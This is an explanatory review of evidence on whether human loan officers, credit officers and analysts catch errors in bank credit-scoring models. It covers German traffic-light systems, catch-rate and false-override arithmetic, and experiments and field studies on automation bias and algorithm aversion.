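# Do human reviewers catch model errors in bank credit decisions? The empirical evidence

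## How a loan application passes through a model and its reviewers

To help decide who gets a loan, banks use credit models, which are statistical or machine-learning systems that estimate how likely a borrower is to default (stop repaying) or recommend approval or refusal. These models make mistakes, and banks and bank supervisors often rely on people to catch them. The reviewer may be a loan officer, who handles the application and sees the model's output; a credit officer, usually in the risk department, who must approve the loan officer's proposal; or an analyst, who examines the model itself and never deals with applicants. EU data protection law also restricts purely automated decisions about individuals, which gives European banks another reason to keep a person in the process.

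How often reviewers catch the model's mistakes depends heavily on at what stage they see the application and on what the researcher counts as a mistake.

### From the application form to the score

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, traces the process for German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The other nine included people from debt counselling, the credit bureau Schufa and BaFin, the German financial supervisor. One interviewee, a bank adviser, described a couple whose case illustrates the process. The man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay was enough to cover the gap.

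Applicants like these enter their data online or with a loan officer in a branch. The officer is partly responsible for preventing input errors, which interviewees often named as an obstacle to getting a loan. But a banking expert complained that application websites and apps have no free text field, so applicants can't enter information the designers did not foresee. The bank's system therefore treats the man in the example as currently having no income.

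The system then works out the couple's creditworthiness from the bank's own data on income, expenses and past account transactions, and from an external credit score. In Germany, this score usually comes from Schufa. It reflects factors such as payment defaults and the number of current loans and credit cards.

Banks usually score applicants with a scorecard. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation describes the method in its manual for examiners of credit card lenders (FDIC 2024), in a chapter dated March 2007. The modeller takes a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts turned out good, 1,000 whose accounts turned out bad and about 750 who were rejected, and looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as current debt or time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns points, and the sum is the score. Management then chooses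 a cut-off, the score below which the bank does not lend, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. The cut-off is a business decision, so one bank can approve an applicant whom another refuses at the same score without either having made an error. Some banks also have a person review applications that score within a set band.

### The traffic light and the people behind it

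The German banks in the HIIG study show the result to their staff as a traffic light. Green means the loan officer should generally approve the loan, and red means the officer should refuse it. Yellow means the system gives no clear recommendation, and the loan officer passes the case to a risk analyst.

Interviewees told Züger and colleagues that these systems apply fixed rules, which follow management's instructions, and do not use machine learning. But BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) reports that automated techniques in German lending typically rest on machine-learning methods such as logistic regression. The accounts differ partly because BaFin defines machine learning very broadly, and logistic regression is a decades-old statistical technique. A bank can also use a regression to produce the score and a set of rules to turn it into a colour. Some staff who worked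 closely with the system were also unclear about this and called it AI, while managers explained that it was rule-based.

Loan officers have very little discretion over how to act on the colour, according to *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a German-language report for practitioners by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025). On a clear green or red, they have in effect none. On yellow, they can add an opinion, which does not bind the analyst. The system does not show officers the score or the data behind it unless they look them up, which they seldom do.

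Risk analysts, by contrast, receive the automated rating together with everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and they appear to have wide freedom to disregard the rating. They typically decide one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible. An expert in credit risk management insisted to the researchers that "people make the decisions", which seems a fair description of yellow cases.

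The couple with the severance pay would not reach the analyst by this route, because the system clearly refuses applications that show no income. Staff re-examine a red light at a higher level only if the loan officer identifies an exception or the customer expressly asks. Officers can also start a manual process outside the system. The same adviser recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that was approved because a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to do everything by hand. He also gave the opposite example, of a credit department that turns down a sound customer because it once had a default in that customer's industry.

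A mistaken red light can thus reach a human reviewer, but only if someone speaks up, while a mistaken green light rarely does, because approval follows almost automatically and the customer has no reason to complain. One exception is a bank that, a financial researcher told the HIIG group, refuses a consumer loan if the employee has a bad feeling about it, although she added that this is more common with mortgages. Nobody in the study counted how many mistaken recommendations the loan officers or analysts corrected. The interviews record how people in the trade describe their work, and Züger and colleagues warn that they conducted few interviews and that other lenders may work differently.

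Human involvement also varies by product. BaFin found that some German banks grant instalment loans fully automatically. Staff are involved mainly when the client is new, and then largely to document the rating and confirm the terms. BaFin found no fully automated building loans. Even where a bank answers a mortgage application within minutes, an employee verifies the data and the value of the property. Corporate loans above a certain size require a second vote.

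### Three different checks

People use "human review" for at least three activities, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A loan officer or other reviewer can check whether the model's output is right for a particular applicant and override it, which means deciding against the model's recommendation. The reviewer's advantage is access to facts that the model lacks. These include soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as an impression from an interview.

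A bank may require a second person to approve a loan officer's proposal before it takes effect, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. The second person, often called a credit officer, reads a file that the loan officer has already prepared and argued for. The credit officer is therefore checking a human judgement, which may or may not have followed the model. The errors to catch include the loan officer's own, such as optimism about a familiar client.

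The risk and compliance staff who check the business units, known as the second line, can validate the model. They examine its design, data, code and results over many borrowers, but do not decide individual loans. The FDIC expects someone independent of the model's designers to validate it before the bank uses it, and expects checks to continue afterwards. These later checks include confirming that the data are complete and accurate, comparing the scores with those from an alternative method, and comparing forecasts with what borrowers went on to do. The last comparison has to wait until enough loans have gone well or badly.

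The German traffic light system shows how easily these activities can be confused. Züger and colleagues describe the referral of yellow cases as the four-eyes principle, and two people do look at each application. But the loan officer makes no binding proposal for the analyst to approve. The analyst makes the decision after weighing an indecisive rating together with the loan officer's opinion. Green and red cases normally get no second vote. A bank could therefore truthfully report that it applies the four-eyes principle even if most of its model's outputs receive very little examination.

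The checks also interfere with one another. The FDIC wants banks to use overrides with considerable caution, because frequent overrides defeat the purpose of a cut-off score. It also warns that adding managerial judgement to a model's decisions can seriously compromise later validation. If officers approve only the low scorers they trust, those borrowers' repayment record no longer shows how well the score works for low scorers in general.

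### What counts as an error

If a model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right. Among 20 borrowers who each have a 5% chance of default, there is a 64% chance that at least one will default, assuming the defaults are independent. The outcome of a single loan, whether default or repayment, therefore doesn't show whether the model was right.

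The outcomes of a group of loans are more informative than the outcome of one. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that one in 20 accounts at a given score will go bad, but the bank observes five in 20. If the true rate were one in 20, five or more of 20 independent borrowers would default only about three times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation. With the same observed rate among several hundred borrowers, chance could be practically ruled out. The bank then needs to recalibrate, which means adjusting the link between scores and default rates. A loan officer could not have seen this error in any one of the 20 files, because it shows up only in the default rate of the group.

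Other errors don't depend on whether the borrower later repays. If someone types an income of 3,000 euros as 300, or the credit bureau's file contains another person's unpaid debt, the score is wrong even if the applicant would have defaulted anyway. A weight that unlawfully disadvantages applicants is also an error regardless of repayment. BaFin found a few rating procedures in Germany that discriminated, for example by gender; the procedures have since changed. The couple with the severance pay had a different problem. Every entry was accurate, but the recommendation was still wrong because there was no field for the decisive fact.

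A wrong output is an incorrect score or recommendation for one applicant, such as one produced from a mistyped income. A model fault is a defect in the model, its code or its data that makes many outputs wrong, such as a discriminatory weight. Loan officers are well placed to find a mistyped income because they can ask the customer for a payslip, but a discriminatory weight is hard for them to find because it shows only across many applicants.

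Studies of human reviewers test for different kinds of error. Experimenters using old loans can count a recommendation as wrong whenever the borrower did the opposite of what it predicted. Some of those "errors" are bad luck that no reviewer could have foreseen, so even an ideal reviewer would score below 100%. Experimenters can instead plant a false entry and see who notices, which gives a clear right answer but doesn't show how common such entries are. Researchers with bank records usually have to rely on later defaults, which, as Züger and colleagues point out, a bank can observe only on loans it granted. If the model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, or a reviewer does so against the model's advice, no later event reveals the mistake. Lending to rejected applicants just to find out would cost too much, so modellers try to fill the gap with assumptions about how those applicants would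 have behaved, a procedure called reject inference.

### Catch rate, false override rate and the break-even point

Once researchers have defined what counts as a wrong model output, they can score a reviewer. Swets (2000) describes the general scheme for yes/no diagnoses. A radiologist may report cancer or no cancer, and either answer may be correct or incorrect, which makes four possible outcomes. A credit reviewer looks for wrong model outputs, and overriding an output counts as judging it wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

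Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer who overrides 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 30 repaired | 90 spoiled | 120 |
| Reviewer accepts | 70 missed | 810 left correct | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is three times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, and so has some ability to tell them apart. But the bank still ends up with 160 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it had used the model alone. Because the model produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones, overriding a small share of the correct ones adds more errors than overriding a larger share of the wrong ones removes.

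The general condition follows from the same count. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, and suppose that the decision is yes or no, so that an override turns a wrong decision into a right one and the reverse. Out of *N* outputs the reviewer repairs *N* × *e* × *c* and spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. If both kinds of error cost the same, the review helps only when

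*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or equivalently *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

With *e* at 10%, the right-hand side is 9, but the example reviewer's ratio of catch rate to false override rate is only 3. To break even with a catch rate of 30%, the reviewer would have to lower the false override rate to 3.3%. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be correct, and here only 30 of 120 are. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) applied the same reasoning to clinical tests, which are worth using only if they produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone.

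The condition is harder to meet when the model is better. At an error rate of 5%, the ratio must exceed 19. At 25%, it only has to exceed 3, and the reviewer in the example would just break even. This somewhat supports the design of the German traffic light, which sends analysts the cases on which the system is least sure. If a rating is little better than a coin toss on those cases, an analyst with modest skill improves on it. The drawback is that nobody closely reviews the cases where the system is confident but wrong.

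The balance also depends on how much each kind of error costs the bank. A bank may lose much of the sum it lends to a defaulter, but it loses only the profit on a loan when it refuses a good customer. If each repair in the example were worth three times what each spoiled decision cost, the 30 repairs would balance the 90 spoiled decisions. In general, one multiplies (1 − *e*) / *e* by the cost of a spoiled decision divided by the value of a repaired one. An applicant whom the bank has wrongly refused would weigh the errors differently.

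Both rates are necessary because people fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when following it would give better results, raises the false override rate. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) suggests that both could occur in German banks, where staff who do not understand the technology may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Staff who expect serious consequences for a single wrong decision may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation, because following it is safer for them personally.

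Many experiments report figures that cannot separate the two failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. It included only experiments with some objective measure of whether people relied on the advice appropriately, yet 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice and only eight measured how often they rejected correct advice. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 outputs in the example scores 90% on accuracy but has a catch rate of zero. The rate of agreement with the model is also a poor measure. The reviewer in the table agrees with the model 88% of the time, but a bank cannot tell from that figure which 12% of cases were in dispute.

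A reviewer who misses a model's error may have deferred to the model, which is automation bias, or may have studied the file independently and made the same mistake. To distinguish the two, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide once before they saw the advice and again afterwards. This is a sensible way to measure deference, but in the German process the analyst receives the rating along with the rest of the file. The participants also differ from bank analysts, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, who have neither a credit analyst's training nor a bank's money at stake.

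### The common claim in three parts

Critics of layered review often argue that extra reviewers make a credit model no safer, because each reviewer leaves the checking to the others. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. The argument combines three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

- Reviewers miss wrong outputs. Testing this takes a set of outputs whose errors the researcher knows, and a count of overrides among both the wrong and the correct ones.
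- Reviewers miss more when they know that someone else will check. For this, a researcher has to compare similar reviewers on similar cases and vary only what they believe about a later check.
- The second check does not make up for what the first reviewer has let slip. Here the researcher needs the number of errors that survive both people, set against the number that survive one person working alone.

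The last claim does not follow from the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer catches 30 of 100 wrong outputs when working alone, but only 20 when a credit officer will review the decisions afterwards. If the credit officer catches 20% of the remaining 80, the two together catch 36, and the bank is better off. The credit officer needs to catch only 12.5% of the remainder to match the original 30. That may be harder than it sounds, because the remaining errors are probably less obvious and the loan officer's proposal may make them look settled. The credit officer will also overrule some correct decisions, which count against the second check just as the 90 spoiled decisions count against the first reviewer.

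## Experiments in which people judge loans with a model's advice

Several experiments on credit models use old loans, which are convenient because the researchers already know which borrowers repaid. Participants read a borrower's details, see a model's prediction and give their own judgment, which the researchers compare with the outcome. Some of these experiments use members of the public, and some use people who work in finance.

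### Members of the public predicting defaults

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained a model on loans that Lending Club, an American online lender, issued in 2015. About a quarter of the 206,913 loans in their data ended in default. The model used seven facts, such as the borrower's income and credit score and the loan's interest rate. Its AUC, a common measure of predictive accuracy, was 0.71. Given a random defaulter and a random repayer, the model would rate the defaulter as riskier 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

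The researchers then recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 40 loan profiles, which contained the same seven facts, and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. Participants received $2 for taking part and up to $2 more depending on their scores.

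Each participant worked in one of six conditions, which differed in whether and how the model's prediction appeared.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.757 |
| Profile and prediction | 0.802 |
| Profile and prediction, with the answer already set to the prediction | not significantly different from 0.802 |
| Profile and prediction, with the facts that pushed the prediction up or down | not significantly different from 0.802 |
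| Profile and prediction, then the loan's true outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| Profile first, then the prediction after a first estimate | 0.813 |
| *Model alone* | 0.823 |

Every group that saw the model's prediction did better on average than people who had only the profile, but all groups did worse than the model alone. Groups that matched the prediction more often tended to score higher.

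Much of the improvement may have come from learning roughly how common defaults are, and little from telling risky borrowers from safe ones. In the sample of 300 loans from which the profiles came, 26% defaulted. Someone who entered 30% for every loan without reading anything would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than people who had both the profile and the prediction. The results for people who made an estimate before seeing each prediction fit this explanation. Those initial estimates scored 0.799 on average, far above the 0.757 of people who never saw the model, and the improvement came suddenly after the first loan.

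Showing participants the true outcomes made their estimates worse. After seeing the first outcome, many began to treat the task as a yes/no question. The share of estimates at 0% rose by a factor of 2.8, and a confident mistake carries a large penalty under the scoring formula.

At the end, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions and the accuracy of the model. More confident participants did not score better in any condition, and in two conditions they scored worse. Each participant had seen a different set of 40 predictions, and some sets were more accurate than others. Participants who had seen more accurate predictions did not rate the model as more accurate, and in the same two conditions they rated it as less accurate.

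Green and Chen also measured how far each estimate moved towards the model's prediction, starting from what people without the model had estimated for the same loan. People who can recognise good advice should move further when the prediction is good. Participants did so only when they saw which facts had driven the prediction. In a parallel experiment about criminal defendants, the same kind of explanation had the opposite effect, so the loan result is weak evidence that explanations help people recognise good advice.

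Green and Chen concluded that people who use such models are "unlikely to recognize and discount any errors that arise". Their experiment supports this for lay people who have the same facts as the model, but the test was hard because only participants in the condition with true outcomes learned who had defaulted. The others had almost nothing by which to judge the model.

### Professionals who knew that a model discriminated

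Professionals might do better, particularly if they are told what is wrong with the model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment that tested this, run by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

To recruit borrowers, the researchers asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play a trust game. Each person borrowed experimental money worth €4.30. An investment tripled the money, and the borrower could then return any part of it to the lender, or nothing. On average, borrowers returned slightly more than they had borrowed. The researchers also had them add up numbers for five minutes to measure performance for a parallel experiment on hiring.

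The team trained models on these results to predict who would do well. The "fair" model used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which they called an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality. It gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians. For lending, the generic model was right in 91.7% of cases and the fair model in 84.5%. The team had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

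In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources (HR), each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Among the bankers, 225 had no model, 239 had the fair model and 241 had the generic one. Participants with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had sent back in the trust game.

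The researchers told participants with the generic model that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the others that relying on the fair model would ensure that they did not discriminate on those grounds.

Participants did not follow either model very much, and they followed the generic one as readily as the fair one. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, for example a plus against a minus, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had, but those with a model earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

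The grades still had some influence. Without a model, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one.

Reviewers can thus fail to filter out a model's errors even when they don't defer to it. To filter errors, a reviewer has to override wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Suppose a reviewer overrides 45% of a model's outputs regardless of whether they are right. If 100 out of 1,000 outputs are wrong, this reviewer corrects 45 errors, leaves 55 and introduces 405 new ones.

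Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Researchers had told the JRC's participants about the fault in the generic model, so the participants only had to correct for it, but on average they did not.

The result may not apply directly to banks, because the trust game is a poor substitute for lending. People send money back in such a game because they are generous or feel obliged, while real borrowers often default because they have run out of money. The stakes were also only a few euros.

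The payment scheme is a further difficulty because following the generic model paid well, so a participant who resisted its discrimination would usually have lost money. Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it for the money. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since people who cared mainly about money would have followed the model far more often than the participants did.

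"Aversion" may also not be the right word. A rate of 55% could come from people who distrust a model or from people who hardly look at its grades. The participants did not choose at random, however, since those without a model preferred applicants with more education, higher incomes and better interviews, as they had said they would.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than a model, and they doubted that a model could rate an interview at all. They were more willing to use a model to analyse data than to guide a decision. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. When their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. A bank that wants its reviewers to stop a profitable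 model from discriminating could have the same problem.

The Commission's short account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), correctly states that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair model as a fair one. Without the 55% figure, readers could easily mistake this for evidence that overseers obeyed both.

### Loan specialists and a simpler score

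In the working paper *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States to judge real loan applications. The participants had an average of 12 years' experience. The applications came from Home Credit, a multinational consumer lender, which had recorded whether each borrower paid on time. Participants saw the amount of the loan and the instalments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. They earned ten cents each time they approved a good borrower or refused a bad one.

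Dreyfuss and Hoong had trained a model on about 300,000 Home Credit applications to score each applicant's chance of repayment from 0 to 100. The model's AUC was 0.79. They wanted to know whether specialists would make better decisions if they saw less information about the score. In three of the five conditions, specialists saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70, which the researchers call coarsening. Every specialist made ten decisions in each condition, in random order, for a total of 7,450 decisions.

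| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |
| *Model alone* | 82% |
| *Approving everyone* | 66% |

Without the model, experienced specialists were barely more accurate than someone who approved every application. The full score raised their accuracy by two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the yes/no message at 50, accuracy was six points higher than without the model and four points higher than with the full score (standard error 1.7 points for both differences). When Dreyfuss and Hoong allowed for differences between the applications, the advantage over the full score fell to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. Specialists were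 also about 7% faster with the yes/no message than with the full score.

Even in the best condition, reviewers made the model's decisions worse. Counting a score above 50 as a recommendation to approve, the model was correct on 82 of every 100 applications. Specialists who saw the yes/no message at that threshold made 74 correct decisions, so they overrode about eight more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. For those who saw the full score, the difference was about 12.

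Showing less information can help. Suppose a specialist leans towards refusing an application, but the model gives a 60% chance of repayment. A specialist who puts too little weight on the model may find 60 unconvincing and refuse. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, the applicant looks the same as one with a score of 90, and the specialist is more likely to approve. But a threshold that is too low encourages some bad approvals. For example, a message that the score is above 30 groups applicants who have a 35% chance of repayment with the safest ones.

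Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that, under certain conditions, the best threshold is close to the score at which someone relying on the model alone would switch from refusing loans to approving them. One condition is that people who follow the message see similar applications to everyone else. Another is that a small change in the threshold does not greatly change who follows the message. In the experiment, the switching point was 50 because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same reward. A bank that loses more from a default than from refusing a good customer would need a higher threshold.

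Banks already group scores into broad categories, as the German traffic light does. The system of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae similarly sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". The experiment suggests that such displays can help staff who would otherwise give a model too little weight, but that a badly placed threshold can remove the benefit entirely.

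The specialists also estimated how likely each applicant was to repay. Most specialists approved applicants they gave more than a 50% chance and refused the rest, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong estimates. Specialists with less time in the industry did worse on their own but gained more from the model. Men and women did about equally well without the model, but men improved almost four times as much with it.

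When the researchers let the specialists choose at the end, 69 took the full score, 45 took a yes/no message and 35 took no model. Of the specialists who had earned most without the model, 57% declined it. This may show that they knew themselves well, but people who are reluctant to follow a model will also gain little when they have to use one.

The design favoured the model, which had access to everything on the specialist's screen and more. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the specialists' own judgement added no predictive information to the model's score, so a specialist could do no better than follow the model every time. In a bank where the loan officer knows something the model does not, hiding the exact score could do harm, because the officer would no longer see which recommendations were close calls.

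### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, obtained a more favourable result from 27 experienced bankers at two branches of a large German savings bank. The bankers advised customers on whether to invest in personal loans from an online lending platform, rather than approving loans themselves. The judgement is similar because good advice depends on whether the borrower will default, but neither the bank's money nor a borrower's application was at stake.

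The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans. It predicted correctly for 73% of loans it had not seen. They then picked 24 loans, balanced between defaults and repayments, and gave each banker ten of them. For each loan, the banker first recommended for or against investing and chose one of seven risk classes. After seeing the model's risk class, the banker could revise both answers. Yang and colleagues withheld the model's recommendation so that the bankers could not simply copy it. For each banker, they drew one initial and one final recommendation at random and paid €10 for each that was correct.

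The bankers moved towards the model's recommendations, and 70% of their 270 final judgements matched them. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the model's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say does not compromise the quality of the advice.

This conclusion is not very secure, because the experiment had only 27 bankers. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from very roughly eight points worse than the model to two points better. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small improvement, or a loss as large as the one in the coarsening experiment's best condition. Yang and colleagues caution that the result depends on the model and on the 24 loans they chose.

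The two reported figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the overrides were right. If the bankers overrode the model in 30 of every 100 judgements and ended up with three fewer correct answers than the model, they must have corrected 13 or 14 wrong recommendations and changed 16 or 17 correct ones to wrong answers. About 45% of their overrides were then right. They needed 50% to match the model's accuracy, but random overrides of a model that is right 70% of the time would be right only 30% of the time. The bankers seem to have had some skill at finding errors, though not quite enough to improve on the model.

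In the second part of the study, bank customers made investments after receiving advice on ten of the loans. For each loan, customers in the banker-and-model group received the advice the bankers had given most often. This advice differed from the model's on two loans, but both were right on seven of the ten. Customers still followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had taken part, especially for risky loans. A further online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate. Human involvement can therefore make advice more convincing without making it better, which may be a problem for anyone checking a recommendation that a colleague has already reviewed.

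In all three experiments with real loans, the reviewers had no facts that the model lacked. They could not call an employer, ask for a payslip or discover that a severance payment would cover a gap in income. The researchers also did not plant errors such as a mistyped income. The experiments show how well people combine a model's prediction with evidence the model has already used. They provide little evidence about the value of soft information, and trials inside working lenders are a better test of that.

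### Telling wrong advice from right

Some experiments from 2026 measure more directly whether people override the outputs they should, though none is about lending. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged 16 online listings with photographs and technical details, and saw advice that a language model produced from the same material. Three car experts decided the correct answers. The researchers registered their plan in advance and chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

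Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials. The advice they overrode was correct in 20.8% of all trials and wrong in 9.7%. Since the advice was wrong in a quarter of trials, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and about 28% of the correct advice (the false override rate).

The participants were 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice. Because a quarter of the advice was wrong, they would have had to be three times as likely to match the 75% accuracy of always accepting it. They reached the right answer in only 64% of trials.

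Mishra and colleagues tried two ways of helping participants. Some also saw the language model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, and some received short written explanations. With both additions, the false override rate fell from 32% to 23%, but the catch rate also fell, from 44% to 35%. Final accuracy rose from 62% to 67% because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. An organisation that measured only accuracy would have missed the fall in the catch rate and concluded that its reviewers had become better at checking.

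The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the fall in false overrides. The researchers found no clear difference in how people handled wrong advice across all four combinations of the two aids. But when they tested only the effect of showing the separate assessments, they found a significant fall in the catch rate, from 42% to 36%.

Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details agreed, although by design this agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing disagreement did not make them more careful. A credit analyst could make a similar mistake when the bank's rating agrees with the Schufa score. If the rating already includes that score, the agreement is partly built in and is weaker confirmation than it seems.

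The car experiment paid everyone a fixed fee, so participants had no financial incentive to be right. They also saw the advice immediately, so those who accepted wrong advice may have deferred to the model or made the same mistake independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. For each case, researchers measure what share of people without advice disagree with the model, and then how much of that disagreement disappears among people who see the advice. Mishra and colleagues had no group without advice, so they could not make this comparison.

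*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement like the yellow light in German lending, in which people receive the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. The questions covered general knowledge, understanding long texts and detecting deception. On the questions where confidence was lowest for GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

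Nearly all of this gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong. The smaller increase was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the help made people better at catching errors.

The researchers also tried choosing between the model's answer and an unaided person's answer based on how confident each was. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions. The model was also often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. A bank can check its scores against repayment records, so it may have a better measure of uncertainty. But a traffic-light system helps only if the cases it marks yellow are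 the ones it gets wrong most often.

Instead of accepting or overriding a model's advice, bank reviewers can often say they are unsure and refer the case to someone else. Advice may make them less likely to do so. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, 853 participants had no control over whether they received advice. Paying for accuracy made those with advice more likely to override it and improved their answers, but people remained less willing to say "I don't know" than they were without advice.

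## Field evidence from lenders whose staff can overrule a model

Unlike participants in the experiments with old loans, staff at a working lender decide on real loans and can phone the applicant, question a colleague or notice something in a meeting. Several research teams have studied such lenders, and some found that people who could overrule a model improved on it. A few teams examined whether staff overruled the model in the right cases, but most compared only default rates or profits, which can improve even if reviewers miss most of the model's errors.

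### Overrides that follow a contradiction

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the most favourable result, from a field experiment in which evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. Across four scenarios, the researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the size of the gain differed between scenarios.

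In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when its reasons did not fit together, and their disagreement was then much more likely to improve the decision. For example, a system might recommend refusing an applicant but display factors that include a steady income and years of punctual repayment.

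Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when the two judged applicants in different ways, but that this did not improve their joint decisions. Too much disagreement made them worse. To illustrate why with hypothetical figures, suppose an evaluator overrides the 20 of 1,000 recommendations that look most clearly wrong and is right on 15, a net gain of ten correct decisions. The evaluator then overrides another 100 that are less obviously wrong and is right on 35, a net loss of 30. The lender ends up with 20 fewer correct decisions than if it had used the algorithm alone.

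According to Lu, showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. They wrongly refused fewer qualified borrowers and did not approve significantly more risky ones. The researchers tested whether evaluators disagreed with the algorithm when it was wrong and agreed when it was right, so the experiment did measure whether people caught errors. Lu gives no catch rate in the interview, so his account is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

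In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) tested the same two aids, a large volume of information and an explanation of the machine's prediction, in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Neither aid alone helped evaluators add anything to the machine's decisions. When evaluators had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and gaps between men and women also shrank.

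The researchers argue that the combination made evaluators think again. An evaluator who learns which facts drove the prediction can connect them with others in the file that had seemed unimportant. If the explanation points to irregular income, for example, the evaluator may look again at the applicant's trade and realise that the work is seasonal. Without the rest of the file, the evaluator has nothing to compare the explanation with. This may be one reason why explanations had so little effect in the experiments with old loans.

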